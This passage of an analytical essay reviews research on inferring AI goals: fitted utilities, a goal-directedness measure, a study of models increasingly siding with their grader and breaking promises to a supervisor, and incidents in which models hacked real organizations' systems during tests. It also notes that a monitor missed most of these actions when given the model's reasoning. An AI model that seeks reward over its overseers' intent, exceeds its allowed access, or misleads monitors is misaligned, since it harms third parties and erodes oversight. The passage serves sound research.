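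| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The high-utility outcome made no reliable difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort improved the work in 25 of them. So the models could write better, and the judges could detect the improvement. The models' work also got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the sponsor.

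Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of incentives. They are right, and the experiment shows that anyone who used the fitted utilities to predict effort would be wrong. But the choices might still express a preference, since a conscientious translator with strong political opinions might also work equally hard for every client.

Other studies have found similar limits. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether one utility function, measured in money, could fit a model's answers to several kinds of question, and found that it could not. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict play in economic games. In every game, every model took more money for itself than predicted.

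A utility function fitted to A-or-B questions thus describes well how a model answers such questions. Calling it the model's objective requires evidence that it also predicts what the model does elsewhere, and so far that evidence is mixed.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well a given goal predicts a system's behavior.

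Their example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. Let obtaining the cheese have a utility of 1 and missing it −1. For an agent with this goal, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility),

where β represents competence. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action more reliably. MEG uses whichever β predicts the mouse best, which here is ln 2, or 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

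0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing would score ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would have the same value, because MEG also allows negative values of β. MEG measures how strongly behavior depends on the cheese, so a researcher has to check separately whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it.

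Without further restrictions, MEG would be trivial in the same way as other utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward other variables, such as the cheese. A system scores 0 for any variable it can't affect. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would reveal little, since the text is its behavior.

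In a small grid world with a cliff, agents that were optimal for reaching a goal region of one to four squares scored lower for that goal as the region grew, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. When the algorithm could choose the utility function, the scores stayed high. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted their movements better than the one for which they were optimal.

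In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that this kind of ambiguity rules out an objective measure of goal-directedness. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can always describe the goal in more detail. They conclude that such a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

This objection goes too far if it means that the score is arbitrary. Once a researcher has chosen the variables, anyone can calculate whether the mouse scores 0.19, just as anyone can calculate the optimal estimate from a stated prior and loss. Experiments can also narrow the choice of variables. If a hungry mouse ignores bread but runs to cheese, relief from hunger predicts its behavior worse than cheese does. But the objection does count against saying how goal-directed a system is without naming the goal. A high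 score also doesn't show that a system represents its goal. A thermostat that turns on the heating exactly when the room is cold would get the top score for keeping the room warm.

An agent that can't do a task can also look uninterested in it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a later method by Everitt and colleagues, who first measure an agent's abilities separately and then work out the best it could do with them. Suppose an agent is 90% accurate at measuring blocks and 90% accurate at stacking them. If the errors are independent, it should succeed about 81% of the time at a task that needs both abilities. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, something other than those two abilities is limiting its performance.

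Another approach uses the network's internal states. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from these states whether a network had learned from sparse or frequent rewards, and treated sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. Such a classifier may recognize the kind of training, but whether it also detects a goal depends on the assumption that networks trained on sparse rewards are goal-directed.

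### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A language model that serves the grader, the automated process that scores answers in training, behaves just like one that serves its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models serve the grader or their users and developers by changing the models' beliefs. Similarly, one could change only a person's beliefs about the weather to find out whether they carry an umbrella because they dislike getting wet or because they believe a mistaken forecast.

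Their method, which they call contrastive synthetic document finetuning, has four steps:

1. Write thousands of documents about a world in which the grader prefers one way of doing something and the users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same tasks.
4. Compare how often each copy chooses the first way.

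The documents describe what people or graders want but never show a model acting on it, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. Højmark and colleagues introduced the beliefs through training rather than through the prompt because a model might recognize a prompt as a test.

The opposition between the two parties matters too. In early experiments with only one party, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned that EU law required a particular coding style, it inferred that the leadership wanted that style as well.

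If *R* is the rate at which a copy chooses the first way, the measure is

log odds of *R* when only the grader wants it − log odds of *R* when only the other party wants it.

A positive score means the model sides with the grader. A model that ignores both parties scores 0, so the method doesn't find reward-seeking in every system.

As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favored the grader, but the result still makes the check less convincing.

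They then applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The beliefs were about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their relative support for users, leadership and EU law changed much less.

In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

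| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke fewer promises in the second condition than in the first, whereas it would have broken more if it had served the leadership. Before the new documents, it already broke its promise about as often as in the first condition, as one would expect if it had learned in training that finishing tasks earns reward.

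Turner argued that reward can shape a model without the model representing reward. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the late checkpoint's behavior depended on what it had learned about its grader. The result is therefore evidence about a goal the model represents, and not only about what predicts its behavior. Like the experiment that changed people's priors and costs together, this experiment tested a situation in which rival explanations predict different results. But it doesn't show whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

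The documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between the documents for each party could bias a single score, but not the rise from one checkpoint to the next. They acknowledge that this rise comes from only one training run.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to examine when reinforcement learning favors reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about reward, over behavior that earns reward without such reasoning. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to take over.

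A simplified example shows why variety might matter. Suppose each success multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1, and a general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each specialized trick. After 100 successes in a single environment, both weights have grown equally, so the trick still has 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy. If the 100 successes instead come from 100 different environments, one from each, each trick's weight has grown only once, while the general strategy's has grown 100 times and is about 12 times that of any trick.

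The same arithmetic would favor doing what the developers intend, if that also earns reward everywhere. Variety favors general strategies, and which one wins depends on the starting point and on how often the rewards depart from what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the diversity of training, so their results are compatible with the hypothesis but don't test it.

### A false belief or a disregard for consequences

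In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, according to Anthropic's July report, a model has to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

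In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their statements alone. The alternative explanation is that the models cared too little whether anyone would be harmed.

Expected loss shows why conduct alone isn't enough to decide between these explanations. Suppose a model assigns probability *p* to its target being real, attacking a real target causes a loss of *H*, and stopping causes a loss of *F* because the task fails. Continuing is then optimal when *pH* is less than *F*. At one point, researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 for this probability and it answered 5%, which would make continuing optimal only if *H* were less than 20 times *F*. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.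 At 1%, *H* could be almost 100 times *F*, so the same conduct would be compatible with much more concern for other people.

To separate the explanations, Anthropic edited transcripts of the incidents, restarted the models from those points and observed what they did next.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the system was real | Continued in about 45% of runs, as it did without the hints |
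| Mythos 5 | A direct statement that the system was real | Never continued by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A sign that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23% of runs, almost always only reading |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that began by stating that the system was real | Stopped in 100% of runs, compared with 5.5% before |

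False belief can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. With the hints, it said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, yet its actions hardly changed. But it didn't disregard consequences completely, since a direct statement stopped the original plan. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7 already recognized that the company was real. Its conduct depended instead on its belief that it had permission, which it almost never questioned. The internal research model's conduct depended most on its belief that the system was a simulation.

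A false belief may itself need explaining. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that its answer was private (27% of the time, compared with 13%). Readings of its internal states gave weak evidence of unspoken doubts, but Anthropic cautions that the tools used for these readings can produce false explanations.

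Anthropic therefore diagnosed both biased reasoning and recklessness. This makes it harder to separate the models' beliefs from their goals, because the drive to finish the task seems to have influenced how they interpreted the evidence. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs if it came right before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. This difference is also hard to explain with a fixed set of beliefs and losses. Part of what looks like indifference may be a tendency to continue what the model has already begun.

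"Complete the assigned task" is still a good ascribed objective for these models, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond it. The intended objective also included leaving other people's systems alone, and by that standard the conduct was wrong whatever the models believed. Their stated beliefs could also mislead an observer. When Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the model's reasoning was included and about half when it was removed.
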